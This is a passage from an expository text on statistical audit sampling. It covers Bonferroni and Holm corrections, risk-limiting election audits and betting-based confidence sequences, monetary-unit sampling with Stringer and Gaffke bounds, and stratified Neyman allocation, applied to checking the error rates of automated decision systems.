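The team could review 300 cases in each of the 20 counties, but it could not be 95% confident that all 20 of the separate 95% bounds are correct. Suppose the true error rate is 1% everywhere. Each county has a 4.9% chance of a clean sample, which would give a bound of 0.99%, slightly below the true rate. The chance that this happens in at least one county is 1 − 0.951²⁰, or 63%. An auditor who then reports only the clean county's result would be treating a chance outcome as evidence that the county makes fewer errors.

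The Bonferroni correction restores the joint guarantee by dividing the 5% risk among the groups. For m groups, each bound may be too low with probability at most 0.05/m. The chance that at least one bound is too low cannot exceed the sum of the separate chances, so it is at most 5%, even if errors in different groups are related. For a clean sample, the corrected bound is

p = 1 − (0.05/m)^(1/n) ≈ ln(20m)/n

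With 20 counties, the bound is about 6/n, twice the usual figure, so 300 clean reviews in a county give a bound of 2%. For a 1% bound, the team needs 597 clean reviews per county, or 11,940 in total, which would take 48 days at 250 a day. The bound grows slowly as groups are added, reaching 7.6/n for 100 groups.

When the aim is to confirm a claim about each group, Holm's method can confirm more claims at the same overall risk. Lonkar recommends it for comparisons planned in advance. The auditor ranks the groups by strength of evidence, then tests the strongest against a limit of 0.05/20, the next against 0.05/19 and so on, stopping at the first failure.

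Suppose an audit tests whether each of 20 counties has an error rate below 2%. It reviews 300 decisions per county and finds no errors in 18 counties and one error in each of the other two. At a true rate of 2%, a county would have a 0.23% chance of a clean sample and a 1.7% chance of at most one error. Bonferroni's method sets a limit of 0.25% for every county, so it confirms a rate below 2% only in the 18 clean ones. Holm's method confirms it in all 20 because its limits for the last two counties are 2.5% and 5%.

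Both corrections require the auditor to list the groups before seeing the results. An auditor who searches the data afterwards may still find a real problem, but needs a fresh sample from the affected group to measure it.

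## Risk-limiting audits: sampling until the evidence is strong enough

An exact upper bound is valid only if the auditor fixes the sample size in advance. That is awkward for election officials, because the number of ballots they need to check depends on how close the race really was. In 2008 Philip Stark, a statistician at the University of California, Berkeley, introduced an audit in which sampling continues until the evidence is strong enough. He later named it the risk-limiting audit.

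The audit starts from a reported outcome, such as "Alice won", and a trustworthy paper record of the votes. Officials set a risk limit, which is the largest chance that the audit will confirm a wrong outcome. They draw ballots at random, read them by hand, and stop once the sample strongly supports Alice's win. If it never does, they count every ballot by hand, and that count replaces the reported result. As Karov and Naor (2023) point out in *New Algorithms and Applications for Risk-Limiting Audits*, the audit checks only who won, so it will confirm a result with counting errors too small to change the winner.

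With a 5% risk limit, at least 95% of wrong outcomes lead to a full hand count. Like the consumer's risk of an acceptance plan, the limit applies only when the outcome being checked is wrong. Correct outcomes are safe, because only a full hand count can overturn a result. Lindeman and Stark (2012), in *A Gentle Introduction to Risk-Limiting Audits*, warn that people sometimes misread the limit as the chance that the final outcome is wrong, which would mean that 5% of confirmed winners actually lost.

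### Audits that look for any error

Hall, Miratrix and colleagues (2009), in *Implementing Risk-Limiting Post-Election Audits in California*, found that 25 US states already required some hand counting after elections. Most of the laws set a fixed percentage of precincts to count and had no sound rule for when to count more. Dopp (2009), in *Checking election outcome accuracy*, calculated the chance that a 3% sample in a race with 500 precincts would include a miscounted precinct if the miscount was just large enough to change the winner. The sample was almost certain to include one in a lopsided race, but the chance was below 10% in some close races.

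A larger sample would fix that problem, but any large sample of paper ballots will contain a few discrepancies because people and machines sometimes read the same pen mark differently. Boulder County, Colorado, designed its November 2008 audit to have a large chance of finding at least one error if an outcome was wrong. The audit found errors in some contests, but the county had no rule for what to do next. Hall and his co-authors argue that auditors should instead aim for a large chance of a full hand count whenever the outcome is wrong.

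The same reasoning applies to automated decisions. A system with an error rate of 0.1% will produce at least one error in 95% of samples of 3,000 decisions. Finding an error in a sample of that size is therefore almost no help in judging whether the rate is below 1%.

### Why repeated looks break an ordinary bound

Suppose a team wants to confirm that a system's error rate is below 1%. It reviews 299 cases, extends the sample to 473 if it finds one error, and extends it again to 628 if it has found two by then. Each sample would be large enough for the number of errors found in it if the team had chosen that size in advance.

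If the true rate is exactly 1%, the chance of a false confirmation rises from 5.0% after the first look to 7.6% after two and 9.3% after three, because each extension gives the team another opportunity to confirm by luck, and the team stops as soon as it does. Ordinary two-sided 95% intervals have the same weakness. The chance that at least one interval misses the true value is about 19% with ten evenly spaced looks and about 37% with a hundred. A tester who never stops looking is certain to reject a true hypothesis eventually, as Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) note in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*.

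### Evidence as winnings in a fair game

Auditors can measure the evidence as a gambler's winnings in a game that is fair if the reported outcome is wrong. Suppose officials report that Alice received 55% of the votes in a two-candidate race. The gambler starts with $1 and bets on each sampled ballot. A vote for Alice multiplies the money by 0.55/0.5 = 1.1, and a vote for her opponent multiplies it by 0.45/0.5 = 0.9. Each multiplier is the probability of that vote if the report is right, divided by its probability if the race was a tie.

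If the race really was a tie, the average multiplier is

½ × 1.1 + ½ × 0.9 = 1

so the gambler's expected wealth after the next ballot equals the wealth before it. A quantity with this property is a martingale, and this one can never be negative. If Alice actually lost, the average multiplier is below 1 and the gambler can expect to lose money.

By Ville's inequality, published in 1939, a nonnegative martingale that starts at 1 has a probability of at most α of ever reaching 1/α. Suppose many gamblers each start with $1, play a fair game without going into debt, and quit if they reach $20. If more than 5% of them reached $20, their average wealth would exceed $1, which is impossible in a fair game. Officials who confirm Alice's win when the product reaches 20 therefore have a risk limit of 5%, however often they check it.

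This is BRAVO, a method that Lindeman, Stark and Yates (2012) described in *BRAVO*. It adapts a test that the statistician Abraham Wald published in 1945. If the first 32 ballots are all for Alice, the audit can stop, because 1.1³² is 21. Usually it takes much longer. If she really received 55%, each ballot adds an average of

0.55 × ln(1.1) + 0.45 × ln(0.9) = 0.0050

to the logarithm of the gambler's wealth. It has to reach ln(20), or 3.0, which takes about 600 ballots on average.

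The number of ballots an audit must sample depends heavily on the margin and hardly at all on the number of votes cast. According to *Bernoulli Ballot Polling* (2018), a five-point margin requires sampling about 2,400 ballots at the same risk limit, four times as many as Alice's ten-point margin. For 255 statewide presidential contests between 1992 and 2008, the median expected sample was 307 ballots. Lindeman and Stark calculated that, at a 10% risk limit, a sample of about 97 ballots could have confirmed Barack Obama's 2008 win in California, where voters cast 13.7 million.

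BRAVO can lead to a full count even when the reported winner is right, if the reported share is too high. In Alice's race, the gambler's wealth tends to grow only if her true share is above 52.5%. If she really received 52%, the product would fail to reach 20 about 45% of the time, and officials would then have to count every ballot. *ClipAudit* (2017) gives an example with a reported share of 70% and a true share of 60%, in which BRAVO would probably lead to a full recount of 50,000 ballots.

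*ALPHA* (Stark, 2022) addresses this by having the auditor re-estimate the winner's share before each draw, using the ballots already seen, and bet on that estimate. The game stays fair because the auditor sets each bet before seeing the next ballot. When the reported shares are wrong but the winner is right, this can greatly reduce the number of ballots needed. In some of Stark's examples, BRAVO needs about 100,000 times as many ballots as ALPHA.

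### From one test to a confidence sequence

The auditor can also use this kind of game to estimate Alice's share. The auditor runs a separate game for every possible value of the share, each one fair if that value is the true one. At any moment, the values whose games have not yet reached 20 form an interval. The game for the true share has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, so there is at least a 95% chance that the interval contains the true share at every moment from the first ballot onward. Statisticians call this series of intervals a confidence sequence. The 95% guarantee of an ordinary confidence interval holds only at a sample size fixed beforehand, as *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022) explains.

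Waudby-Smith, Stark and Ramdas (2021) proved in *RiLACS* that any confidence sequence gives a risk-limiting audit. Officials confirm that Alice won as soon as the whole interval for her vote share lies above 50%. If she did not win, her true share is 50% or less, so officials can wrongly confirm her win only if the interval misses her true share, which happens in at most 5% of audits.

The price is a wider interval. Howard, Ramdas and colleagues (2018), in *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences*, give a simple formula, which for yes-or-no data after t cases becomes

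estimate ± 0.85 × √( (ln ln(2t) + 0.72 ln(10.4/α)) / t )

With 1,000 cases and α = 0.05, the margin is 6.5 percentage points, compared with at most 3.1 for an ordinary interval. Howard and colleagues also constructed tighter sequences that stay within twice the ordinary width. The simple formula is a poor choice for low error rates because its margin is always wide enough for the variance of a 50% rate, whereas betting methods can give a narrower margin when the variance is smaller.

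Researchers are now applying confidence sequences to AI systems. In *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026), several AI judges assess every case as it arrives, and a random draw determines whether a person also reviews it. The chance of human review can depend on the judges' verdicts and on past results, but not on the unknown correct answer. The resulting intervals are valid no matter when the auditor stops.

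### Election pilots and current use

Hall and colleagues report four audits in three California counties in 2008, all with a 25% risk limit. They believed these were the first risk-limiting audits. In a countywide Marin race, officials counted 3% of the 121,295 ballots. For a school tax measure in the same county, with only 6,157 ballots, they had to count more than two-thirds.

In the school measure, one badly miscounted batch of ballots could have reversed the result. Officials rolled ten-sided dice to choose six of the eight main batches from polling places and six of the eight batches cast by mail. A single bad batch therefore had a two-in-eight chance of being missed, which is where the 25% came from. The hand count cost $1,501, or 35 cents per ballot. In Yolo County, the sample contained two one-vote errors, one in each direction, and the audit stopped because the errors were below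 a limit set in advance. A rule that demanded a full count after any error would have required a hand count of all 36,418 ballots.

The team concluded that its methods were too complex for routine use, partly because election software did not export data in a usable form. Simpler methods such as BRAVO followed. By January 2020, Colorado, Nevada, Rhode Island and Virginia required risk-limiting audits by law, and by August 2022 fifteen states required or allowed them. Rhode Island's Board of Elections has used *PROVIDENCE* (2022), a method that lets officials draw ballots in rounds without fixing the size of each round beforehand.

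BRAVO is a polling audit, in which officials look only at the votes on the sampled ballots. A comparison audit also checks each sampled ballot against the voting machine's record of it, which takes far fewer ballots in close races. At a 10% risk limit and a five-point margin, Lindeman and Stark's comparison rule needs 96 ballots if all of them match their records, while a polling audit needs more than 1,800 on average. But a comparison audit requires officials to find the exact ballot that each record describes. When voters feed their own ballots into a machine, the ballots drop into a bin in random order to protect privacy, so finding one can mean searching a whole batch.

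Fuller, Harrison and Russell (2026), in *Sublinear Risk-Limiting Audits from Direct Ballot Selection and Statistical Ballot Manifests*, reverse the search. Officials pick a paper ballot at random, read the number the machine printed on it and look up the matching record. Duplicate numbers could defeat this method, because several ballots could match one correct record while false records matched none, so the audit also checks the sample for repeated numbers. For Connecticut at a one-point margin, direct selection needs 55% fewer ballots than the best polling methods.

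Fuller and colleagues also propose a faster way to compile the manifest, the list of how many ballots each batch contains. Officials normally compile it by hand, which can take 95% to 99% of the total audit time in large states. The researchers would instead use the machine's counts, check them against rough estimates made by weighing or measuring the stacks, and count a random sample of batches exactly. In their model of California with a three-point margin, this makes a comparison audit about 438 times faster and a polling audit 27 times faster.

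### Testing a claim about decisions

Suppose an agency claims that its system's error rate is below 1%. The auditor starts with a wealth of 1 and bets that the rate is 0.2%, at odds that would be fair if it were exactly 1%. Each correct decision multiplies the auditor's wealth by 0.998/0.99 = 1.0081, and each wrong one multiplies it by 0.002/0.01 = 0.2. If the true rate is 1% or more, the wealth has at most a 5% chance of reaching 20.

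If the sample contains no errors, the auditor can confirm the claim after 373 cases, since ln(20)/ln(1.0081) is about 372. Each error divides the wealth by five, and it takes another 200 correct decisions to recover. The table compares this test with exact bounds for sample sizes fixed in advance.

| Errors found | Cases needed, stopping at any time | Cases needed, size fixed in advance |
|---|---|---|
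| 0 | 373 | 299 |
| 1 | 574 | 473 |
| 2 | 775 | 628 |
| 3 | 976 | 773 |

The betting test lets the team keep looking, but it needs about a quarter more cases than a fixed sample for the same number of errors. Its advantage is that an unlucky early error does not ruin the audit. If the true rate is 0.2%, a fixed sample of 299 contains at least one error 45% of the time, in which case the team has to start again with a fresh sample. The betting test eventually confirms the claim, after 622 cases on average, which takes a team reviewing 250 cases a day about two and a half days.

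An optimistic bet can fail to confirm a true claim, as in Alice's race. The auditor's wealth tends to grow only if the error rate is below about 0.5%, so at 0.7% the evidence will probably shrink even though the claim is true. To reduce this risk, the auditor can adjust the bets based on earlier cases, as in ALPHA, or split the initial dollar among several bets, as Waudby-Smith and colleagues do.

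Election auditors have a general method for translating such claims. *Sets of Half-Average Nulls Generate Risk-Limiting Audits* (Stark, 2020), known as SHANGRLA, reduces audits of many voting systems to checking whether the average of a list of numbers is above one-half. In a simple race, a vote for Alice counts as 1, a vote for her opponent as 0 and any other ballot as ½. The agency's claim resembles an election in which "right" needs more than 99% of the vote. Under Stark's rule for such contests, a right decision counts as 1/(2 × 0.99), or about 0.505, and a wrong one as 0, so the average is above one-half exactly when the error rate is below 1%. The method also accepts values in between, so an auditor could give serious errors more weight than trivial ones.

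SHANGRLA also helps with claims about many groups. In a demonstration with Canada's 2019 election results, Waudby-Smith and colleagues confirmed the Liberal win in Waterloo, Ontario, after about 160 ballots by testing the party against each of six rivals. They needed no Bonferroni correction because the audit confirms the win only if all six tests succeed. If a rival had really won, the test against that rival would have had at most a 5% chance of succeeding. An auditor can likewise confirm that all 20 counties have error rates below 2% by testing each at the 5% level. But an auditor who reports individual counties as they pass still has to correct for the number of tests.

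### What elections have and decision streams lack

Yesterday's decisions, like ballots already cast, are a fixed population, so an auditor can treat them as a closed election. A live stream supports a weaker conclusion, because Ville's inequality covers only the case where the error rate was at least 1% throughout. Reaching 20 shows that the rate was below 1% at some point, not that it is below 1% today. Howard and colleagues' confidence sequences allow for a changing rate, but they estimate its average over all cases so far.

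The auditor also needs a complete list of decisions. Fuller and colleagues warn that errors in a ballot manifest, the list used to draw the sample, can invalidate an audit once they are about as large as the margin of victory. Decision logs have the same vulnerability, because a log that omits 1% of decisions can hide an error rate of 1%. An agency could borrow their approach by comparing the log with an independent total, such as the number of payments that left its bank account.

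The paper record is harder to replace. A voter can check a paper ballot before casting it, and the law generally treats a full hand count as the true result. But Stark stresses that risk-limiting audits check only the counting. If machines print the wrong name on enough ballots and voters do not notice, a perfect audit will confirm the wrong winner. The file behind an automated decision often has the same weakness, because it contains the data that the system used. If the system wrongly refused someone's claim because an employer misreported their wages, a reviewer who reads only the file will agree with the refusal.

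Auditors can sometimes create an independent record. Karov and Naor propose a risk-limiting audit of a national census to check whether the census gives each region the right number of seats in parliament. Many countries already visit a random sample of households a second time, and the audit compares those answers with the original ones. A benefits auditor could similarly contact claimants and employers, at a much higher cost per case. The comparison would still depend on the second set of answers being right.

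A full count is the hardest feature to reproduce. At 250 cases a day, reviewing one day's million decisions would take 4,000 days, or about eleven years. Without a full count, the betting test still limits the chance of confirming a false claim to 5%, even if the auditor stops sampling at a deadline. But the audit is no longer risk-limiting by Hall and colleagues' definition, because nothing ensures that anyone corrects the errors when the claim is false.

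An agency therefore has to decide in advance what to do if the audit does not confirm its claim. It could suspend the system at a deadline, although a slow audit does not prove that the claim is false. To test for that, the auditor can place a second bet in the opposite direction, that the error rate is 3%, in a game that is fair at 1%. Each error then triples the auditor's wealth, and each right decision reduces it by 2%. If the wealth reaches 20, there is strong evidence that the agency's claim is wrong. Zhou and colleagues use a similar pair of tests to look for groups of cases on which an AI system performs badly. Their auditors can choose cases freely, so they can show that such a group exists but cannot estimate the average error rate.

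*Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (2026) instead has reviewers correct errors as they work. The system attaches a confidence score to each decision, and an auditing policy chooses which decisions people review. Only wrong decisions that nobody reviews count as final errors. The policy keeps their share at or below a chosen target, apart from an excess that shrinks toward zero over time, even if the pattern of errors changes in response to earlier reviews. The agency never has to do a full count, but it has to keep reviewing decisions for as long as the system runs.

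## Financial audit sampling: weighting decisions by money

A company's auditor has to judge whether the totals in its accounts are right. The percentage of entries with errors is a poor guide to this because it counts a small error the same as a large one. Financial auditors therefore developed a method that samples dollars instead of entries and puts an upper bound on the total amount of error. The method also suits automated payments, where one wrong decision can cost thousands of times as much as another.

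### What the auditor wants to bound

Accountants call an error in financial statements a misstatement. A misstatement is material if it is large enough to influence a reasonable investor's decisions. Materiality applies to the statements as a whole, so the auditor sets a lower figure, the tolerable misstatement, for each account, such as the money that customers owe. This is the most error the account could contain without making the statements materially wrong when combined with errors in other accounts.

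The definition comes from *AS 2315*, the sampling standard of the PCAOB, which regulates auditors of US public companies. The standard has applied since 1983, and its latest amendment takes effect on December 15, 2026. The AICPA, the accountants' institute, has a counterpart, AU-C 530, for audits of private companies and other organizations. Both standards also permit nonstatistical sampling, in which auditors rely on judgment instead of calculating the risk of a wrong conclusion.

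The risk of incorrect acceptance is the chance that a sample leads the auditor to accept a materially misstated account. It corresponds to the consumer's risk in an acceptance plan. Auditors often think of it as 5%, but they may allow far more if they have other evidence. The PCAOB illustrates this with a formula:

risk allowed for the sample = overall audit risk / (inherent risk × control risk × analytical risk)

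Inherent risk is the chance of a material misstatement if the company had no controls. Control risk is the chance that its controls miss such a misstatement, and analytical risk is the chance that the auditor's other checks also miss it. If these are 100%, 50% and 30%, an overall risk of 5% allows a 33% risk that the sample misses it too. A clean sample needs only about 37% as many selections as it would at a 5% risk. The saving depends on the auditor's judgment that the controls catch half of such misstatements. An auditor of automated decisions should be wary of that judgment, because the operator's own checks may use the same faulty data as the system.

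### Sampling dollars instead of payments

Suppose a benefits agency's system has recorded $10 million in payments, and the auditor sets the tolerable misstatement at $300,000. Monetary-unit sampling treats every recorded dollar as a sampling unit.

1. The auditor divides $300,000 by 3.00, the constant for a clean sample at 95% confidence. The result is an interval of $100,000, which means 100 selections.
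2. The auditor lists the payments with a running total.
3. The auditor picks a random dollar among the first 100,000 and then every 100,000th dollar after it.
4. Reviewers check in full each payment that contains a selected dollar.

With a random start at dollar 37,250, the list might begin like this:

| Payment | Recorded amount | Running total | Selected dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $12,000 | $12,000 | none |
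| 2 | $40,000 | $52,000 | 37,250 |
| 3 | $3,000 | $55,000 | none |
| 4 | $150,000 | $205,000 | 137,250 |
| 5 | $45,000 | $250,000 | 237,250 |

A $1,000 payment has a 1% chance of selection, a $40,000 payment has a 40% chance, and a payment of $100,000 or more is always selected. The PCAOB advises auditors to examine individually any item whose misstatement could reach the tolerable amount on its own, and the fixed interval ensures that they do. Because these items are not really a sample, auditors count their errors at actual value.

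For the other payments, the auditor calculates the taint, which is the error as a share of the recorded amount. If the system paid $5,000 and should have paid $4,000, the taint is 20%. Let B be the total recorded amount, bᵢ the recorded amount of payment i and eᵢ its overstatement. A randomly chosen dollar falls in payment i with probability bᵢ/B, so the average taint of randomly chosen dollars is

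Σ (bᵢ/B) × (eᵢ/bᵢ) = Σ eᵢ / B

The recorded amounts cancel, so the average taint equals the total misstatement as a share of total book value. The auditor therefore only has to estimate an average of numbers between 0 and 1.

### The Stringer bound

If every error were total, each selected dollar would be simply right or wrong, and the auditor could use the exact upper bound. The accountant Kenneth Stringer extended that bound to partial errors in the 1960s. The auditor ranks the taints from largest to smallest, t₁, t₂, t₃ and so on, and calculates

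bound = interval × (3.00 + 1.74t₁ + 1.56t₂ + 1.45t₃ + …)

The coefficients are the differences between successive constants for zero, one, two and three errors (3.00, 4.74, 6.30 and 7.75). Pap and van Zuijlen (2000), in *Modified Stringer bounds*, use exact binomial bounds instead of these constants, which gives slightly lower results.

If all 100 selections are correct, the bound is $300,000 and the agency's book passes. If one payment is overstated by 20%, the bound is

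$100,000 × (3.00 + 1.74 × 0.20) = $334,800

and the book fails. The best estimate of the total misstatement is still only $20,000, or 20% of one interval. The auditor has too little evidence to accept the book, but no good reason to think that it is materially wrong.

Like an acceptance plan that allows no errors, this plan can fail a book whose misstatement is well below the tolerable amount. Suppose 1% of the dollars are in payments overstated by 20%, making the true misstatement $20,000. The 100 selections will include at least one of these payments about 63% of the time, and the book will then fail, although its misstatement is one-fifteenth of the tolerable amount. With 200 selections and an interval of $50,000, the book would pass with as many as ten such errors, so it would be very unlikely to fail.

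Missing files can also change the result. The PCAOB tells auditors to consider whether their conclusion would change if they treated an unexamined item as misstated. Counting one payment with no supporting documents as a total error would raise the agency's bound from $300,000 to $474,000, so the auditor would need to find other evidence about that payment.

### How far auditors can trust the bound

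The Stringer bound is usually too high because the 3.00 in its formula allows for undiscovered errors of 100%, even when every error found is small. But the textbook margin of error is far worse, because it assumes that the sample shows how large the errors can be. For the book with one 20% error, it gives an upper bound of about $53,000. In *Bounds for monetary-unit sampling in auditing*, Berger, Chiodini and Zenga (2020) reject such bounds because the distribution of errors is often very skewed. They propose an alternative to the Stringer bound based on empirical likelihood, a method that weights the sampled values without assuming a particular distribution.

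Auditors adopted the Stringer bound without a proof that it reaches its stated confidence. Simulations suggested that it does, and Pap and van Zuijlen showed that it does for large samples at confidence levels of 50% or more. The theory is much weaker for smaller samples. Pap and van Zuijlen cite a 1992 result by the statistician Peter Bickel that, under certain conditions, guarantees a confidence of only 0.95ⁿ⁺¹ for a nominal 95% bound with n selections, where n is greater than 1. For 100 selections, that is less than 1%. They also mention an example in which the bound falls short of its stated level. There still seems to be no general proof at the confidence levels auditors use.

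Pap and van Zuijlen favor the "all or nothing" method, a variant with a guarantee that holds at any sample size. The auditor randomly converts each taint into a total error or no error, so a 20% taint has a 20% chance of counting as a total error. The exact binomial bound then applies. For the agency's book, the bound would be $295,000 four times out of five and $466,000 otherwise. The average is $329,000, the same as the binomial version of the Stringer bound. However, few agencies would accept a result that depends on an extra random draw.

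A better option became available in July 2026, when Vlassis and Thomas (2026), in *An Exact Distribution-Free Test for Means of Nonnegative Random Variables*, proved a conjecture that Norbert Gaffke had published in 2005. The proof guarantees the coverage of Gaffke's confidence bound for an average of independent values between 0 and 1. The taints meet this condition if the auditor draws each dollar independently. The method adds one imaginary total error to the sample, gives all the values random weights that sum to 1, and takes the 95th percentile of the weighted average as the upper bound. For the book with one 20% error among 100 selections, the bound is 1 − 0.04^(1/100), or about $317,000. The book still fails, but this bound is lower than either version of Stringer's.

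In *Gaffke's confidence interval for the mean of bounded data is inadmissible*, Ming, Ramdas and colleagues (2026) found Gaffke's interval the shortest of those they tested. ("Inadmissible" refers to a proof that the underlying test can be improved slightly, which does not yet yield a generally useful shorter interval.) *Exact, narrow and fast* (Abraham, 2026) provides free software that computes Gaffke's interval in under a millisecond. In Abraham's calculations for samples of 30 with three possible values, its coverage never fell below 95%, while that of the textbook interval fell as low as 31%. The guarantee requires independent draws, which selecting every nth dollar does not provide. An auditor who wants the guarantee can review all the large payments first and then draw dollars from the rest at random, with replacement.

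None of these bounds deals well with understatements. A payment recorded at $100 that should have been $1,000 has only a 0.1% chance of selection in the agency's audit. The missing $900 is also nine times the recorded amount, which violates the formulas' assumption that an error is never larger than the record. A refused claim, recorded at $0, has no chance of selection. The PCAOB warns that auditors cannot find omitted items by sampling recorded ones, and suggests sampling from a source that includes them, such as shipping documents when a company may have left out sales. A benefits auditor could sample applications instead of payments.

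A payer that wants to show that a clinic was overpaid by at least a certain amount needs a lower bound on the overpayment. *A representative sampling plan for auditing health insurance claims* (2007) proposes a plan for this purpose that groups claims by dollar amount and samples from each group separately.

### Risk-limiting financial audits

Shekhar, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Risk-limiting Financial Audits via Weighted Sampling without Replacement*, combined dollar-weighted sampling with the betting methods of election audits. They defined a risk-limiting financial audit as a procedure that produces an interval, no wider than a chosen width, that contains the misstated share of the book with at least a chosen probability. It estimates an amount, whereas an election audit tests an announced result. The auditor keeps drawing items until the interval, taken from a confidence sequence,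 is narrow enough.

After each review, the auditor calculates

Z = taint × item's share of the book / item's chance of selection in that draw

On average, Z equals the misstated share remaining in the unreviewed items. The confidence sequence comes from betting on the values of Z, with one game for each possible total. The true misstatement is also certain to be at least what reviewers have already found, and at most that amount plus everything they have not yet reviewed.

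The formula also shows that an auditor should ideally select each item with probability proportional to its misstated amount, because Z would then be the same for every item and a single draw would give the answer. The auditor does not know those amounts, but an AI system that reads the invoices and receipts may be able to predict them. Shekhar and colleagues use such predictions in two ways.

If the predictions are known to be accurate, for example within 10% for every item, the auditor can use them to set each item's chance of selection. Without that assurance this is risky, because an item that the AI system scores as error-free would never be drawn. When the accuracy is unknown, the auditor selects by recorded amount and uses the predictions only to adjust Z. The adjustment is the difference between the sampled item's predicted taint and the average prediction, multiplied by a factor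 learned from earlier draws. Since this difference averages zero, bad predictions cannot bias the result. If the predictions turn out to be unrelated to the errors, the factor shrinks and they have little effect.

The researchers tested this on simulated books with a mixture of large and small transactions. They compared selection by recorded amount with equal-chance selection, repeating each audit 500 times and aiming for a 95% confidence interval five percentage points wide. Selection by recorded amount needed clearly fewer reviews, especially when a few transactions held most of the money. Equal-chance selection without the two certain limits had to review every item. Predictions within 10% of the truth further reduced the number of reviews. Another test used less reliable predictions, 250 repetitions and a target interval half as wide. The more closely these predictions tracked the errors,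 the more reviews they saved, and they had little effect when they tracked the errors poorly.

These simulations are favorable in one respect, because either the large or the small transactions were misstated by 40% to 50%, far more than an auditor would expect in a working payment system. The main result that carries over to such a system is the interval's validity, which doesn't depend on the AI's accuracy. The accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers funded the research.

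Similar methods have since appeared for other kinds of audit. *Not All Mislabels Are Equal* (2026) uses betting to audit the labels in a dataset. It draws cases from groups and limits each bet according to the most extreme value the next label could produce. An auditor who can fix the sample size in advance can instead use Gaffke's interval, which Abraham found to be 17% to 20% shorter than a betting interval for samples of up to 30. Betting methods remain useful when the auditor wants to stop early or let AI predictions guide the audit.

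### Stakes other than money

An auditor can replace dollars with any other measure of what is at stake, as long as it can be summed across decisions. Suppose an insurer's system decides on requests for nursing facility stays that total 50,000 days. The auditor treats each requested day as a unit and samples at an interval of 500 days, which gives 100 selections. A request for 40 days has an 8% chance of selection, and a request for five days has a 1% chance. If the system approved 30 of 40 days for a patient who was entitled to all 40, the taint is 25%.

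A sample with no errors would give an upper bound of 1,500 wrongly refused days, and this one error would raise it to about 1,720. The sampling units are requested days, not approved days, so a request that the system refused completely keeps its full chance of selection.

To use this method here, someone must assign a stake to every decision before the draw, and no wrong decision may do more harm than its stake. Days of care meet both requirements reasonably well as a measure of stake. The auditor has to assign points to harms of different kinds, and the bound then applies to total points. A result of 3% could therefore mean many minor harms or a few grave ones.

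The second requirement fails when the audited system records the stake incorrectly. For example, suppose a hospital system screens referrals and scores their urgency, with a total of 100,000 points and a sampling interval of 1,000. It misinterprets the symptoms of 50 patients, scores each case at 1 point instead of 100, and turns them all away. The real harm is 5,000 points, but these cases make up only 50 points in the sampling frame, so 100 selections will miss all 50 patients about 95% of the time. If the system made no other errors, the auditor would then report an upper bound of 3,000 points. The bound would therefore be too low in about 95% of samples, although the method is meant to limit this to 5%.

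Such mistakes are likely to occur together, because the misreading that leads to a wrong refusal also makes the case look unimportant. Overstating the stakes does less damage. Reviewers see those cases more often than necessary, and the bound in points remains valid, although the inflated total makes the same harm look like a smaller percentage.

The best protection is a stake from a source the system does not control, such as the number of days a doctor requested. If none exists, the auditor can give every refusal the highest stake it could plausibly have. This restores the guarantee but gives all refusals the same chance of selection, so the auditor can no longer concentrate on important cases. Reviewers can rescore a small extra sample, drawn with equal chances, to estimate how often the recorded stakes are too low.

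## Stratified and risk-weighted sampling

Monetary-unit sampling selects large payments more often than small ones because more money depends on them. An auditor can also select decisions more often if they are more likely to be wrong. The simplest way is to divide the sampling frame into strata (groups defined before sampling) and draw a separate random sample from each. The strata could be counties, types of claim or ranges of a risk score.

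Let Wₕ be the share of all decisions that fall in stratum h, pₕ its error rate and nₕ the number of its decisions that people review. The auditor multiplies the error rate found in each stratum by Wₕ and adds up the results. The standard error of this estimate is approximately

SE = √( Σ Wₕ² × pₕ(1 − pₕ) / nₕ )

The estimate is valid even if the risk scores are badly calibrated, as Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*. The auditor uses the scores only to sort decisions into strata, then estimates the error rate in each stratum from a random sample.

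### Dividing the reviews among strata

Under proportional allocation, each stratum's share of the reviews equals its share of the decisions:

nₕ = n × Wₕ

Neyman allocation, named after the statistician Jerzy Neyman, gives the smallest standard error for a fixed total of n reviews:

nₕ = n × WₕSₕ / Σ WⱼSⱼ, where Sₕ = √( pₕ(1 − pₕ) )

Sₕ is the standard deviation of the review results in stratum h. A stratum therefore gets more reviews if it is large or if its results vary a lot.

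Suppose a system marks 2% of its decisions as high-risk, and 10% of those and 0.1% of the rest are wrong. The overall error rate is 0.02 × 10% + 0.98 × 0.1% = 0.298%. The table shows what an auditor can expect from 2,000 reviews.

| Design | High-risk reviews | Low-risk reviews | Errors found, on average | Standard error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple random sample | about 40 | about 1,960 | 6 | 0.122 |
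| Proportional | 40 | 1,960 | 6 | 0.118 |
| Neyman | 325 | 1,675 | 34 | 0.083 |
| Equal | 1,000 | 1,000 | 101 | 0.100 |
| Mostly high-risk | 1,900 | 100 | 190 | 0.310 |
| Only high-risk | 2,000 | 0 | 200 | none |

Proportional allocation barely helps here, because a simple random sample already contains the strata in about the right proportions. Neyman allocation reduces the standard error by about a third. A simple random sample would need about 4,350 reviews to match that precision. A team that reviews 250 cases a day would take more than 17 days to complete them, instead of eight days with Neyman allocation.

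Even so, Neyman allocation gives 84% of the reviews to the low-risk stratum. That stratum holds 98% of the decisions, 49 times as many as the high-risk stratum, while its standard deviation is only about 9.5 times smaller. A small uncertainty about its error rate therefore affects the overall estimate more than a large uncertainty about the high-risk stratum's error rate.

The formula requires error rates that the auditor does not yet know, so the auditor uses a guess or data from an earlier audit. A moderately wrong guess usually reduces precision only slightly. If the low-risk error rate were really 0.5%, the split above would give a standard error of 0.172 percentage points, compared with 0.185 for a simple random sample and 0.168 for the best possible split.

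### Weighting by the chance of selection

The Neyman sample contains about 34 errors in 2,000 reviews, or 1.7%, almost six times the true rate. The auditor corrects for this with inverse-probability weighting, which weights each reviewed case by one divided by its chance of selection. On a day with a million decisions, the audit covers 325 of 20,000 high-risk decisions and 1,675 of 980,000 low-risk ones. Each high-risk error counts as about 62 wrong decisions, and each low-risk error as about 585.

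In general, if decision i has a chance πᵢ of selection, the estimate is

estimated error rate = (1/N) × Σ yᵢ/πᵢ, summed over the reviewed decisions

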